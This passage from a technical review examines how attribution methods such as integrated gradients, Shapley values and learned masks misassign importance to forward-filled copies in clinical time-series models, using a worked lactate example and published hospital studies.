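A result loses a tenth of its original influence every hour, and a new test adds half a point to the score regardless of its result. The table divides the score for a lactate 3 standard deviations above the mean among the inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same numbers when computed against a fixed baseline of zero for both the value and the indicator.

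| Case | Baseline for elapsed time | Value | Indicator | Elapsed time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New result | 0 hours | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Result 5 hours old | 0 hours | 2.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Result 5 hours old | 10 hours | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The five-hour-old result has the same score in both rows, but the attribution to its age depends on the baseline. Its age lowers the score compared with a new result and raises it compared with a ten-hour-old one. Neither attribution is wrong, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing the baseline.

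The attribution also depends on how the indicator is coded. In the table, the missing test gets no credit because zero means "not measured" in both the patient's record and the baseline. With the opposite coding, which Lipton and colleagues use, a baseline of zero means "measured" and the missing test would score −0.5, although the prediction would be the same. An all-zero baseline with the table's coding is also contradictory, because the zero indicator means the test was not done this hour, while zero hours since the last test means it was.

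Attribution can even shift between a value and its missingness without changing any prediction. Lipton and colleagues show that in a linear model with zero filling, adding a missingness indicator is equivalent to choosing a different fill value. If lactate has weight $w$ and its missingness indicator has weight $\theta$, a gap contributes $\theta$, as if the analyst had filled it with $\theta/w$. With $w=1$ and $\theta=-1$, the explanation attributes a one-point drop in the score to the missing test. If the analyst drops the indicator and fills the gap with −1, every prediction stays the same, but the explanation attributes the drop to a low lactate.

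Indicators can duplicate each other much as copied values do. Sharafoddini and colleagues found seven groups of indicators with correlations of at least 0.95, because staff order the tests in each group together. One group contains bilirubin and three liver enzymes. A doctor who requests liver tests changes all four indicators with one decision, and a method that scores them separately divides the credit for that decision among them. Adding up the scores for the group is more informative.

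### A cancer model whose indicators are always one

Including indicators doesn't help if the imputation step overwrites them. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) used records of 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. Its model reads 39 laboratory variables over 10 to 30 days and predicts which of 162 diagnoses will appear in the next two years. Of the laboratory values, 43.1% were observed. Creatinine was available 86% of the time, but some blood-cell counts were available only about 12% of the time.

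A separate neural network fills in the remaining missing values. The prediction model also receives an indicator for each variable, but every indicator equals one because the network has already filled every gap. The model's inputs show on which days staff took blood, but the indicators don't show which tests they ordered.

Lübberstedt and colleagues say this protects against learning from doctors' suspicions. A model given only the number and spacing of measurements reached an average area under the curve of 0.649, against 0.734 for the full model. When they shuffled which variable went into which input, the figure fell to 0.57. They conclude that the predictions depend on the test results rather than on doctors' decisions to order them.

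The shuffling test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Imputed values may differ from real ones in ways a network can detect, for example by varying less, and shuffling the variables would disrupt this signal as well. The model probably can't infer exactly which tests staff ordered, but it may still get some information about them from the imputed values.

To find out which variables matter, Lübberstedt and colleagues set a variable's values and its indicator to zero on every day and measured how much worse the predictions became. Removing glucose lowered the area under the curve for type 2 diabetes by 0.036, and removing one estimate of kidney function lowered it for kidney disease by 0.043. These figures combine the effects of measured and imputed values. For a blood-cell count available 12% of the time, the result would mostly reflect values the imputer estimated from other tests. The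 analysis also includes no score for the number and spacing of blood draws, although these alone predict better than chance.

Retraining without the imputer hardly changed performance on the Munich patients, but lowered the area under the curve by 0.021 on MIMIC-IV and by 0.015 on an American myeloma registry. The imputer may therefore have helped the model transfer to other hospitals by hiding the pattern of orders, although better estimates of the missing values could also explain the difference.

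### Reporting value, age and absence separately

For each variable, an explanation meant for clinicians should report the measured value, its age and the absence of a test as separate entries.

The entry for the value gives the result, when it was measured and one score for its whole filled run. The entry for age gives the score for elapsed time and the age used for comparison. For the old result in the table, the entries would read "lactate 5 mmol/L, measured 5 hours ago: +2.25" and "5 hours old instead of new: −0.75". If the model doesn't receive the elapsed time, the explanation should still include the age, but without a score.

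The entry for absence combines the indicators of tests that staff order together and includes the effect of any default value. For the earlier patient whose lactate row held only a default, the explanation should list "no lactate test: −1.97" rather than a low lactate. If an imputer estimated the missing value from other tests, the explanation should label it as an estimate, unless the analyst can trace its score to the measurements used to estimate it.

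## Removing a measurement without creating an impossible record

An attribution method scores a result such as "lactate 5 mmol/L, measured 5 hours ago" by comparing the model's prediction with what it would have predicted without that result. Shapley values, occlusion, learned masks and most tests of whether an explanation matches the model therefore need a rule for removing a result. The usual rules change each grid cell separately. On a forward-filled grid, this removes only part of a measurement, or a value that nobody measured.

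### Zeroing one cell of a filled run

In the lactate example, tests at hours 1 and 5 produce the row 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and a score of 5.4375. Setting the hour 1 cell to zero, the average lactate level, lowers the score by 0.0625. This understates the test's effect, because without that test the pipeline would have filled hours 1 to 4 with the average and the score would have been 0.9375 lower. Zeroing the hour 6 cell overstates the effect of a measurement at that hour. It lowers the score by 3, more than zeroing any other cell, although no test was done at hour 6.

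If a patient was tested at hours 1 and 5, forward filling can't produce the row 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, because the first four cells must hold the same number. The values alone don't reveal the problem, since the row could belong to a patient whose first test came at hour 2. But a model that also receives the observation mask gets contradictory inputs, because the value changes at hour 2 and the mask shows no test then. The pipeline could never produce this combination, so the model's output for it may not reflect how it handles real records.

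Computing Shapley values requires many such inputs. With six cells as separate players, the values depend on the model's output for all 64 combinations of present and absent cells. If zeros replace the absent cells, only 4 of the 64 rows have the same number throughout each filled run. Drawing the absent values from other patients usually breaks up the runs too.

### Average, previous and neighbouring values

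The table shows how far the lactate score falls when different rules remove each value. Hour 1 has no earlier result, so the mean serves as its previous value.

| Removal rule | Hour 1 result | Hour 5 result | Hour 6 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in one cell | 0.06 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Previous value in one cell | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Previous value from this cell to the end | 5.44 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average result at the same time, then refill | 0.94 | 4.5 | – |
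| Nearest other result, then refill | −0.47 | 1.5 | – |
| Delete the result, then refill | 0.94 | 1.5 | – |

Putting the mean in the hour 6 cell shows what the model would have predicted if a new test at hour 6 had come back average. A doctor deciding whether to repeat the test might want to know this, but it doesn't show the effect of any result in the chart.

The previous value is a better replacement for a copy, because removing the copy then changes nothing. For a measurement, replacing only its own cell isn't enough. Replacing only the hour 5 cell gives the row 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, as if the second result had arrived an hour late. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) therefore carry the previous value forward when they remove an important observation to test an explanation. But if the replacement continues to the end of the record, removing the hour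 1 result also removes the hour 5 result, and the whole score disappears. DeltaSHAP, a Shapley method for patient monitoring, also uses forward filling to remove values.

Dynamask, Crabbé and van der Schaar's learned mask, can replace a value using earlier values, later values or both. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses a version that replaces each value with a moving average of earlier ones. With a two-hour average, the 3 at hour 5 becomes 2 and its copy at hour 6 becomes 2.5. As with other local averages, copies deep inside a filled run can't look important, but a new test that confirms a stable abnormal value can't either.

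Which cells a mask hides also depends on its goal. Enguehard describes a "deletion game", in which the mask hides as little data as possible while lowering the prediction as much as possible, and a "preservation game", in which it hides as much as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. Dynamask uses the second. For the model that outputs the highest lactate value in the row, with zero as the replacement, a mask that preserves the output of 3 needs to keep only one of the last two cells, either the measurement or the copy. To lower the output, the mask has to hide both.

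### Samples from a generative model

A generative model can replace a removed value with one that fits the patient's history. Tonekaboni and colleagues do this in their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time). It scores a set of variables $S$ at hour $t$ by

$$I(S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big),$$

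where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the shift in the prediction when all the data for hour $t$ arrive. The second is the part of the shift that remains unexplained when only the variables in $S$ are known. To calculate it, FIT samples the other variables from a recurrent network trained on patients' records and averages the resulting predictions.

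FIT can still attribute a change in prediction to a forward-filled value. The lactate score rises from 4.875 at hour 5 to 5.4375 at hour 6 because another 3, copied from an earlier test, enters the sum. Suppose a model turns this score into a probability. Lactate is the only variable, so FIT's second term is zero and FIT assigns the whole shift in probability to hour 6, when no test took place.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, handle repeated values differently. Their method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), removes a variable over a whole stretch of hours. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at hour $b$ when a generator replaces the variable from hour $a$ to hour $b$. The importance of hour $a$ is then

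$$I(S,a,b)=i(S)_a^b-i(S)_{a+1}^b ,$$

and the second term is zero when $a=b$. The final score averages this over the predictions in a window, 10 hours long in the main experiments.

An ideal generator trained on forward-filled data would learn to repeat the last value. If lactate is removed from hours 5 and 6, the generator fills both cells with 2, and the hour 6 score changes by 1.5. If lactate is removed from hour 6 alone, the generator fills in 3 again and the score stays the same. The hour 5 measurement therefore gets an attribution of 1.5, and its copy gets 0. If the generator starts from the mean, the hour 1 result gets 3.9375 and its copies also get 0, so all the importance falls on measured cells. The first result gets 72% of it because the second is credited only for the rise from 2 to 3.

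A real generator won't fill a run so neatly. Leung and colleagues' generator adds separate random noise at each hour, so it might fill a run with 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. Forward filling would produce such a row only if staff had repeated the test every hour.

The window also helps WinIT find delayed effects. In one simulation, the outcome changed as soon as a spike appeared in the data, and in another it changed two steps later. On a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect, FIT's score fell from 0.803 to 0.002 with the delay, because FIT uses only the prediction at the time of the observation. WinIT scored 1.0 without the delay and 0.996 with it.

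### The same tests with average results

An analyst can also keep every test at its original time and change only the results. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019) did this in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, where recurrent networks predict death, kidney injury and diagnoses from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay. Their baseline for integrated gradients is a patient who had the same measurements taken at the same times, but with the population median for every result.

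A baseline that sets every result to the median but keeps the test times avoids impossible inputs. Zhang and colleagues interpolate between results and carry the last one forward. If every result moves halfway to the median, which is zero after normalisation, so does every filled value. The pipeline could therefore have produced every grid on the path from the baseline to the patient, and the indicators never contradict the values. The same is true of forward filling with a default of zero. The baseline may still be unrealistic, because a patient with only median results would probably not have had so many tests.

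The method doesn't measure the effect of ordering a test, because the indicators have the same values in the baseline as in the patient's record and so always score zero. Zhang and colleagues' main network did use indicators, and without them its area under the ROC curve for predicting death fell from 0.867 to 0.858. The published formula also scores each variable at each time separately, but it doesn't specify whether a measurement's score includes the filled values that depend on it. In the lactate example, the hour 5 result scores 1.5 without its copy and 4.5 with it.

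### Deleting the result and refilling

Deleting a result from the raw record and refilling shows what the model would have predicted if nobody had done the test. Deleting the hour 5 result lowers the score by 1.5, while changing it to an average result lowers the score by 4.5. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the model would still have had the earlier value of 2 without the test, whereas an average result would have replaced that value with 0.

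Refilling after deleting a measurement produces a grid that the pipeline could output, but the patient record may still be unrealistic. Staff order bilirubin and liver enzymes together, so a record with only one of them missing may be rare. Deleting the whole group of results is more realistic, but it can't show which one affected the prediction.

Deletion is also harder to search over than a learned mask. A mask can blend a value with zero gradually, so gradients can show which way to adjust it, but a measurement is either in the record or not. Deleting each of 50 results in turn takes 50 runs of the model, while testing every combination would take more than $10^{15}$.

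*Contimask* (Moebus, Braun and Holz, 2025) uses neuroevolution, which repeatedly makes random changes to neural networks and keeps the better variants. This search needs only the model's predictions for each altered record, not gradients, so an alteration can simulate a record in which some of the data were never observed. Moebus and colleagues also adapted existing perturbations for regular time series to irregular ones and examined when they still work. They describe their study as the first to evaluate perturbation-based explanations for models of irregular time series.

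Contimask was tested on a sepsis prediction task with 90% of the data missing, where it detected how structural differences in the data can bias the models. Rules that change only the values can miss this kind of bias because they leave the timing and number of measurements intact. The models were built for irregular series, so the finding doesn't show how much importance copied values receive in a forward-filled grid.

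### When a test shares the method's removal rule

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists two common tests of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the highest-scoring inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs are kept. Both tests need a rule for removing inputs, and a test that uses the same rule as an attribution method favours that method.

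Suppose one explanation ranks the lactate copy at hour 6 first, and another ranks the lactate measurement at hour 5 first. If the test replaces the top cell with zero, the first explanation scores higher, with a drop of 3 against 1.5. If the test deletes measurements and refills, the second scores higher, with a drop of 1.5 against 0, because hour 6 has no measurement to delete. Occlusion with zero always gets the top score on the first test when only one cell is removed, because it ranks cells by the same change that the test measures.

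Faithfulness correlation has the same weakness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it as a test that replaces random groups of inputs with baseline values and correlates the change in the output with the sum of each group's scores. With a baseline of zero, the cell-by-cell lactate scores get a correlation of 1, even though 71.3% of the importance is in filled cells. An explanation that assigns each run's total to its measured cell gets only 0.18, whatever the size of the groups. The test treats filled copies as separate inputs, so it penalises an explanation that credits their importance to the original measurement.

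Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for linear models, which attribution method scores best depends on how the test removes inputs. When the test replaces inputs with zero, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods. When it adds uniform noise instead, saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are the best. This is because replacing an input with zero changes a linear model's output by the weight times the input's value, while adding noise changes it by an amount that depends on the weight but not on the input's value.

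They found the same instability in an image classifier, where the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods depended strongly on the removal rule. None of the existing rules they tested both removed the information and kept the images similar to real ones. They tested only images, but zeroing part of a forward-filled run involves the same trade-off.

Leung and colleagues found that the choice of rule also matters for hospital data. They predicted death from 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory tests in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. Their first test removed the 50 highest-scoring observations per patient, replacing each one and all later values of the same variable with the value just before the removed observation. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients.

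This test penalises methods that highlight recent hours, because flagging an early cell removes most of a variable's history while flagging the last one removes only that cell. Leung and colleagues tried a second rule that stops replacing cells once the value has changed by more than one standard deviation, and a third that also fixes the total number of replaced cells. WinIT performed best under all three rules, but the relative performance of gradient methods and other removal methods changed.

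A stopping point based on the size of the change doesn't always match the end of a filled run. Lactate rises by exactly one standard deviation at hour 5, so removing the hour 1 result would also erase the hour 5 result. The observation mask would show where to stop.

An attribution method doesn't always score best on a test that replaces values in a similar way. FIT and the test that Tonekaboni and colleagues used both replace values with something based on the patient's past. With 50 observations removed, FIT ranked first for predicting death, with a drop of 0.133 against 0.095 for the runner-up. For predicting treatments such as ventilation, it ranked sixth of seven methods, with a drop of 0.050 against 0.072 for the best.

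### Three removal rules on the same hospital data

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, by Yeo, Kang and colleagues, gives the most detailed clinical comparison of removal rules. Their method breaks a model's internal state into learned patterns, each tied to a few variables and time periods. Using 48-hour records from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, they compared it with older methods on five models that each predicted death, readmission and long stays.

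They tested explanations with three rules for removing a measurement: delete it, replace it with the variable's median in the training data, or replace it with the patient's nearest other value in time. The table shows how far the predictions moved for one of the models, a transformer that reads a list of measurements. Larger movements indicate better explanations.

| Method | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
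|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal island autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.197 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.191 | 0.085 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Random choice | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.022 |

The methods' rankings depend on the rule for removing a measurement. The new method comes first on four of the five models when the measurement is replaced with the nearest value, on two when it is deleted and on one when it is replaced with the median. Only some of these leads exceed the margin of error. On the STraTS model, Dynamask scores 0.252 with deletion, more than twice the score of any other method. With the nearest value it scores 0.034, about half the best score.

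The median results fit the pattern of methods scoring better when they replace values by the same rule as the test. Yeo and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients and chose the median because it gave better faithfulness scores. In the test that also used the median, integrated gradients then came first on three models. Temporal saliency rescaling, which used the same baseline, came first on a fourth, and both methods were within 0.001 of the winner on the fifth. But Dynamask and TimeSHAP, a Shapley method for sequences, used whichever rule the test used, and they mostly did worse than integrated gradients.

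The new method may have had its own advantage, because part of it is trained to select patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when dropped, which is close to what the tests measure. But this training doesn't explain the whole lead, because the same objective applied directly to the model's hidden states scored only 0.038 with the nearest value.

Yeo and colleagues use the nearest value as their main rule because they consider it the most realistic, but it can hide the effect of a persistent abnormality. If a patient's lactate is high in every test, replacing one high result with another barely changes the prediction. The nearest value can also come from the future. In the lactate example, the rule replaces the hour 1 result with the value of 3 from hour 5, which raises the score by 0.47.

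Several older methods had to be changed to run on such sparse data. Dynamask and TimeSHAP score every cell in the grid, so Yeo and colleagues kept only the scores for observed cells. Otherwise, the tests would have used some of their limited removals on empty cells, and removing those has no effect on these models. On a forward-filled grid, the copied values do affect the model, and dropping their scores would discard 71.3% of the importance in the lactate example.

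FIT and WinIT normally need a generator trained on complete, regular series. Yeo and colleagues tried training one that accounted for gaps, but both methods worked better when they simply deleted measurements without using a generator. WinIT's low scores are therefore for this adapted version, not the one Leung and colleagues tested. ExtremalMask did no better than random highlighting even after adaptation, so Yeo and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.

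## Assigning importance only to measurements

An analyst can avoid assigning importance to filled cells in four ways: hide their scores, add them to the score of the measurement the cells repeat, treat each measurement as one player, or explain changes instead of values. In the lactate example, the hour 5 result gets 96%, 83%, 55% or 28% of the importance, depending on the procedure.

### Hiding the scores of filled cells

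This is the quickest procedure, and it works with any method that scores cells:

1. Compute the scores on the filled grid as usual.
2. Use the observation mask to blank out every filled cell.
3. To report shares, divide each remaining score by the sum of the remaining scores.

In the lactate example, this leaves 0.0625 for the hour 1 result and 1.5 for the hour 5 result, or 4% and 96% of their sum. The explanation is no longer complete, because the two scores add up to 1.5625 while the prediction is 5.4375 above the baseline. Multiplying both scores by 3.48 would restore the total, but the hour 1 result would still get only 4% of it, or 0.22, although its filled run contributes 0.94.

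The remaining scores are the same as those for the mean-filled row 2, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0. So for a weighted sum with a baseline of zero, hiding the copies gives the attributions for a mean-filled grid that the model never received.

Hiding also changes the comparison between variables, as the earlier example with an hourly heart rate shows.

| Summary | Heart rate | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all cells | 3.94 | 5.44 |
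| Sum over measured cells | 3.94 | 1.56 |
| Average per measured cell | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Average per filled run | 0.66 | 2.72 |

Lactate contributes more than heart rate to this prediction, but hiding the scores of forward-filled copies makes it appear to contribute less than half as much as heart rate. Heart rate keeps its whole score because it has no copies. Averaging over the measured cells ranks lactate slightly above heart rate again, but the lead is small because most of lactate's effect is still missing.

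*Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of average. Its model, trained and tested on 9,496 patients from the Copenhagen region, estimates the risk of death within 30 days of an injury. The researchers set missing values to zero after scaling and gave the model a separate input that marks which data are present. To rank the time-series inputs, they averaged absolute SHAP values over "measured (nonzero) positions only", so that variables with many gaps could be compared with those with few.

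One hour after first contact, the Glasgow Coma Scale had the highest average importance of the continuous variables, at 0.048 per measurement, followed by oxygen saturation at 0.024. At 12 hours, opioids (0.056) and infusion fluids (0.054) scored higher per entry than the coma scale (0.029). These averages measure the importance of a single entry, while a variable's overall importance also depends on how often staff record it.

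The grid in this study has no forward-filled copies, so hiding the scores of filled cells loses less information than in the lactate example. It can still lose some, because the SHAP method used 1,000 real patients as baselines and a zero-filled cell differs from most of them. The cell can therefore have a nonzero score, which the average leaves out.

The word "nonzero" could mislead anyone who copies the method, because a zero can be a real measurement. Millarch and colleagues chose how to scale each variable by the shape of its distribution, and one option was robust scaling, which usually subtracts the median. Their patients' median coma score was 15, the score of a fully conscious person. If the software scaled the coma score this way and selected cells by value, it would have turned the most reassuring score into a zero and discarded it as missing. The article doesn't make clear whether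 the selection used the values or the presence marker.

A zero for a drug records that staff gave none, so a filter that keeps only nonzero values would discard real information. On a forward-filled grid, the same filter would keep copied values, because they are rarely zero. For example, it would keep all six lactate cells. Using the observation mask avoids all of these mistakes.

### Adding up each filled run

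Instead of discarding the copies' scores, the analyst can return them to the measurement:

1. Use the mask to label each cell with the measurement that it holds or repeats.
2. Compute the scores on the filled grid.
3. Add up the scores in each filled run and report the sum at the time of the measurement.
4. Report the scores of default values separately, because no measurement lies behind them.

The hour 1 result then gets a score of 0.9375 and the hour 5 result gets 4.5. The scores again add up to 5.4375, and their shares of that total are the 17.2% and 82.8% found earlier.

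#### Why the sum is exact for integrated gradients

The integrated gradients scores in a run $R_k$ add up to the score that the measurement would get if the method were applied to the whole pipeline $f(g(r))$, provided that the baseline has the same value, $b_k$, in every cell of the run.

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the actual values, every cell in the run holds $b_k+\alpha(r_k-b_k)$. Forward filling would produce the same cells from a record in which the laboratory had reported $b_k+\alpha(r_k-b_k)$ at the time of the real test. The path through the grids is therefore also a straight path through possible records, and

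$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t\in R_k}\mathrm{IG}_t
&=(r_k-b_k)\int_0^1\sum_{t\in R_k}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_t}\,d\alpha\\
&=(r_k-b_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(g(r))}{\partial r_k}\,d\alpha .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the difference between input and baseline, $r_k-b_k$, is the same for every cell in the run. The second uses the chain rule for forward filling. The last expression is the definition of integrated gradients for the measurement $r_k$.

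The proof assumes that the test times stay fixed, so the mask and the elapsed times must be the same in the baseline as in the patient's record. It also assumes that default values equal the baseline. If they differ, the scores of the default values become an extra entry for the default.

Some common baselines break the condition. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared a baseline of zeros with the average of the training series at each time point. That average can change from hour to hour, so it may vary within a filled run. Baselines taken from real patients, such as those in the trauma study, have their own runs, which start and end at different hours.

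Using a constant baseline may reduce quality only slightly. Papadeas and colleagues found that constant and average baselines usually performed about equally well, although the average was better in some cases. Their five datasets included gestures, eye movements and starlight, but no hospital records.

#### Why the sum can fail for Shapley values

Suppose a model outputs 1, which raises an alarm, only if lactate is high at hour 5, lactate is high at hour 6 and blood pressure is low. Otherwise it outputs 0. The laboratory measured lactate once, at hour 5, and forward filling copied the result to hour 6.

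With three cells as players, the alarm starts when the last of the three arrives. Each cell arrives last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3, and the two lactate cells together get 2/3. But the hospital took only two measurements, one of lactate and one of blood pressure. If those measurements are the players, each arrives last in half of the orders and gets 1/2.

The gap widens as the run gets longer. If the alarm required $L$ high lactate cells, all filled from the same result, their scores would add up to $L/(L+1)$. A result that fills five cells would get 5/6 of the credit and leave 1/6 for blood pressure, although both facts are equally necessary.

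Treating each hour's lactate as a separate player can also understate lactate's importance. If the alarm requires low blood pressure and a high lactate in *either* hour, each lactate cell is decisive in only one of the six orders. The two cells' attributions add up to 1/3, while a single lactate player would get 1/2.

For a model that outputs the highest lactate value in the row, summing the attributions in each run gives 1.33 for the hour 1 result and 1.67 for the hour 5 result. Treating each run as a single player would give 1 and 2.

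Adding up Shapley values over a run is safe when the run doesn't interact with other inputs, as in a weighted sum, but neural networks on clinical data are unlikely to meet that condition. Adding up single-cell occlusion scores is worse. For the highest-value model, every cell scores zero, so the sums are zero too. The analyst should instead replace the whole run at once.

The proof for integrated gradients doesn't mean that its answer is the only fair one. A smooth version of the first alarm multiplies the two lactate cells by a blood pressure term. When every input goes from 0 to 1, integrated gradients give the two lactate cells a total of 2/3. They also give the lactate result 2/3 when they explain the pipeline, because the pipeline multiplies by that result twice. Integrated gradients give a measurement more credit when the model uses it more often, but Shapley values with one player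 per measurement don't.

#### Putting the sum back on a heatmap

Some software requires a score in every cell, but copying a run's total into each of its cells would count it repeatedly. In the lactate example, the scores would add up to 12.75 instead of 5.4375. Papadeas and colleagues had the same problem with SHAP scores for segments of a series. They divided each segment's score by its length, which preserves the total, and this improved the quality measures in the vast majority of cases.

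For a filled run, that fix would split the importance of the hour 5 result evenly between hours 5 and 6, putting half of it back on the copy. Writing the whole 4.5 in the measured cell and leaving the copy blank also keeps the total right.

Papadeas and colleagues also found that segments of equal length usually worked as well as boundaries chosen by an algorithm. That finding shouldn't carry over to filled grids, where the mask shows the true boundaries. Splitting the six hours into two halves would group the last copy of the hour 1 result with the hour 5 result, so a tenth of the second half's score would belong to the wrong test.

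### Making each measurement one player

The alarm example suggests a more direct approach, in which the measurements themselves are the players and the pipeline does the filling:

1. List the measurements in the raw record.
2. For a given set of them, delete all the others, rerun the filling code and run the model on the new grid. The code also recalculates the mask and the elapsed times.
3. Add the measurements one at a time in random order, record how much each one changes the prediction, and average over many orders.

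The lactate example has two players and so only four possible records.

| Results kept | Row after filling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Hour 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.9375 |
| Hour 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 4.5 |
| Both | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 5.4375 |

The hour 1 result adds 3.9375 if it is included first and 0.9375 if it is included second, for an average of 2.4375. The hour 5 result adds 4.5 if included first and 1.5 if included second, for an average of 3. Their shares of the total are 44.8% and 55.2%.

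The hour 1 result gets far more than the 17.2% it had from its filled run, because it also works as a backup. If nobody had measured lactate at hour 5, the model would have used the old result in hours 5 and 6. A clinician may not expect an outdated result to get credit for hours when a newer one had replaced it. To avoid this, the analyst can keep every test at its real time and set the absent results to the average, as Zhang and colleagues did for integrated gradients. The shares then return to 17.2% and 82.8%, and the method still gives 1/2 to lactate in both versions of the alarm.

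Deleting a test changes its indicator, while replacing its result does not. In the earlier model that adds half a point for any new test, deleting a new result of 3 removes both the value and the indicator. If there is no older result to carry forward, the measurement is credited with all 3.5 points, including the half point for ordering the test. A reader who needs separate entries for the result and the decision to test can't get them from this version.

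A test that nobody ordered gets no importance score, so the effect of its default value becomes part of the starting prediction, which is the model's prediction for an empty record. The scores add up to the patient's prediction minus this starting prediction. An explanation should include the starting prediction, because otherwise readers can't see when a low predicted risk is due to missing tests.

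*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) gives indirect support for larger players. Kim and Park argue that scoring cells separately breaks up patterns that the model uses as a whole. Their players are blocks of related variables over a stretch of time, and every cell belongs to exactly one block, so the usual properties of Shapley values still hold. The method recovered known patterns in artificial data 24.4% better than the strongest competitor. It also had the best faithfulness scores on four real datasets covering human movement, power systems, heart signals and finance.

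However, GroupSegment-SHAP places segment boundaries where the statistics of the data change, and the study doesn't deal with imputation. On a forward-filled grid, its segments could split a run of repeated values or join two runs. The method also hides blocks of cells without rerunning the fill. Its results support using units larger than a cell, but the study didn't test measurements as units.

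The main drawback is computing time, even though there are fewer players than cells. A grid with 48 hours and 40 variables has 1,920 cells. If 72% are empty, as in the PhysioNet sepsis data, about 540 contain measurements. One random order of these measurements takes about 540 runs of the filling code and the model, so 25 orders take about 13,500. Treating tests that staff request together as one player reduces the number of runs.

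### Explaining changes in the input

A copy by definition equals the value before it, so subtracting each hour from the next turns every copy into a zero. This gives a procedure that needs no mask:

1. Fill the grid forward.
2. Keep the first column, and replace every later value with its difference from the hour before.
3. Attribute the prediction to these differences, with zero as the baseline.

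The lactate row becomes 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The first value affects all six hours, whose weights add up to 1.96875, so it contributes 3.9375. The rise from 2 to 3 affects only hours 5 and 6 and contributes 1.5. The first value therefore gets 72.4% of the attribution, the later rise gets 27.6%, and the copies get none. If the model expects ordinary values, the analyst can avoid retraining it by adding a step before it that sums the differences back into those values.

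In *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) instead trained their model directly on hourly differences. Their data covered 9,855 stays in the children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles, with 398 variables per hour. Of these stays, 4% ended in death. Because they forward filled the values before subtracting, the difference was zero wherever nobody had recorded anything new. After 12 hours, the network's area under the ROC curve was 0.93, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 for two standard severity scores.

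They explained the predictions in two ways. The first, learned binary masks, looks for the smallest set of differences that brings the predicted risk to zero at every hour when the method erases them:

$$M^{*}=\arg\min_{M}\; f(M\odot x)+\lambda\lVert 1-M\rVert_1 .$$

Here $M$ has a one for each entry kept and a zero for each entry erased, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables cell by cell. The second term penalizes each erased entry. Erasing an entry that is already zero adds to the penalty without changing the input, so this method never selects a filled cell. It also can't show evidence in favour of survival.

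The other method was KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to the model's outputs for many combinations of present and absent inputs.

#### Can a zero entry have a score?

Ho and colleagues write that KernelSHAP, unlike the binary masks, can give a score to a zero entry. In their example, 0.20 of a child's predicted risk comes from an epinephrine dose that did not change during the hour. If this were right, filled cells could again receive importance.

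The statement conflicts with their own removal rule. Their version of KernelSHAP removes an entry by setting it to zero. Removing an entry that is already zero therefore never changes the prediction, whatever other entries are present, so its exact Shapley value must be zero. The statement is true of versions of KernelSHAP that instead replace absent inputs with values from other patients.

Any nonzero score for an entry that has no effect on the prediction must come from the approximation. KernelSHAP fits its regression to a sample of the combinations of inputs, and sampling error can give such an entry a nonzero coefficient. Ho and colleagues suspect that "ad hoc approximations" explain some of the differences between their two methods.

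This could affect their published rankings. Drugs take 10 of the top 50 places with KernelSHAP but only 4 with the binary masks. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to drug doses staying unchanged for long periods, because only KernelSHAP gives weight to these unchanged hours. But the rankings average absolute scores over each child's stay, so random errors around zero add up instead of cancelling, and some of the importance of drugs may be noise. A simple safeguard is to check that all zero entries score zero, or to leave them out of the set of players from the start.

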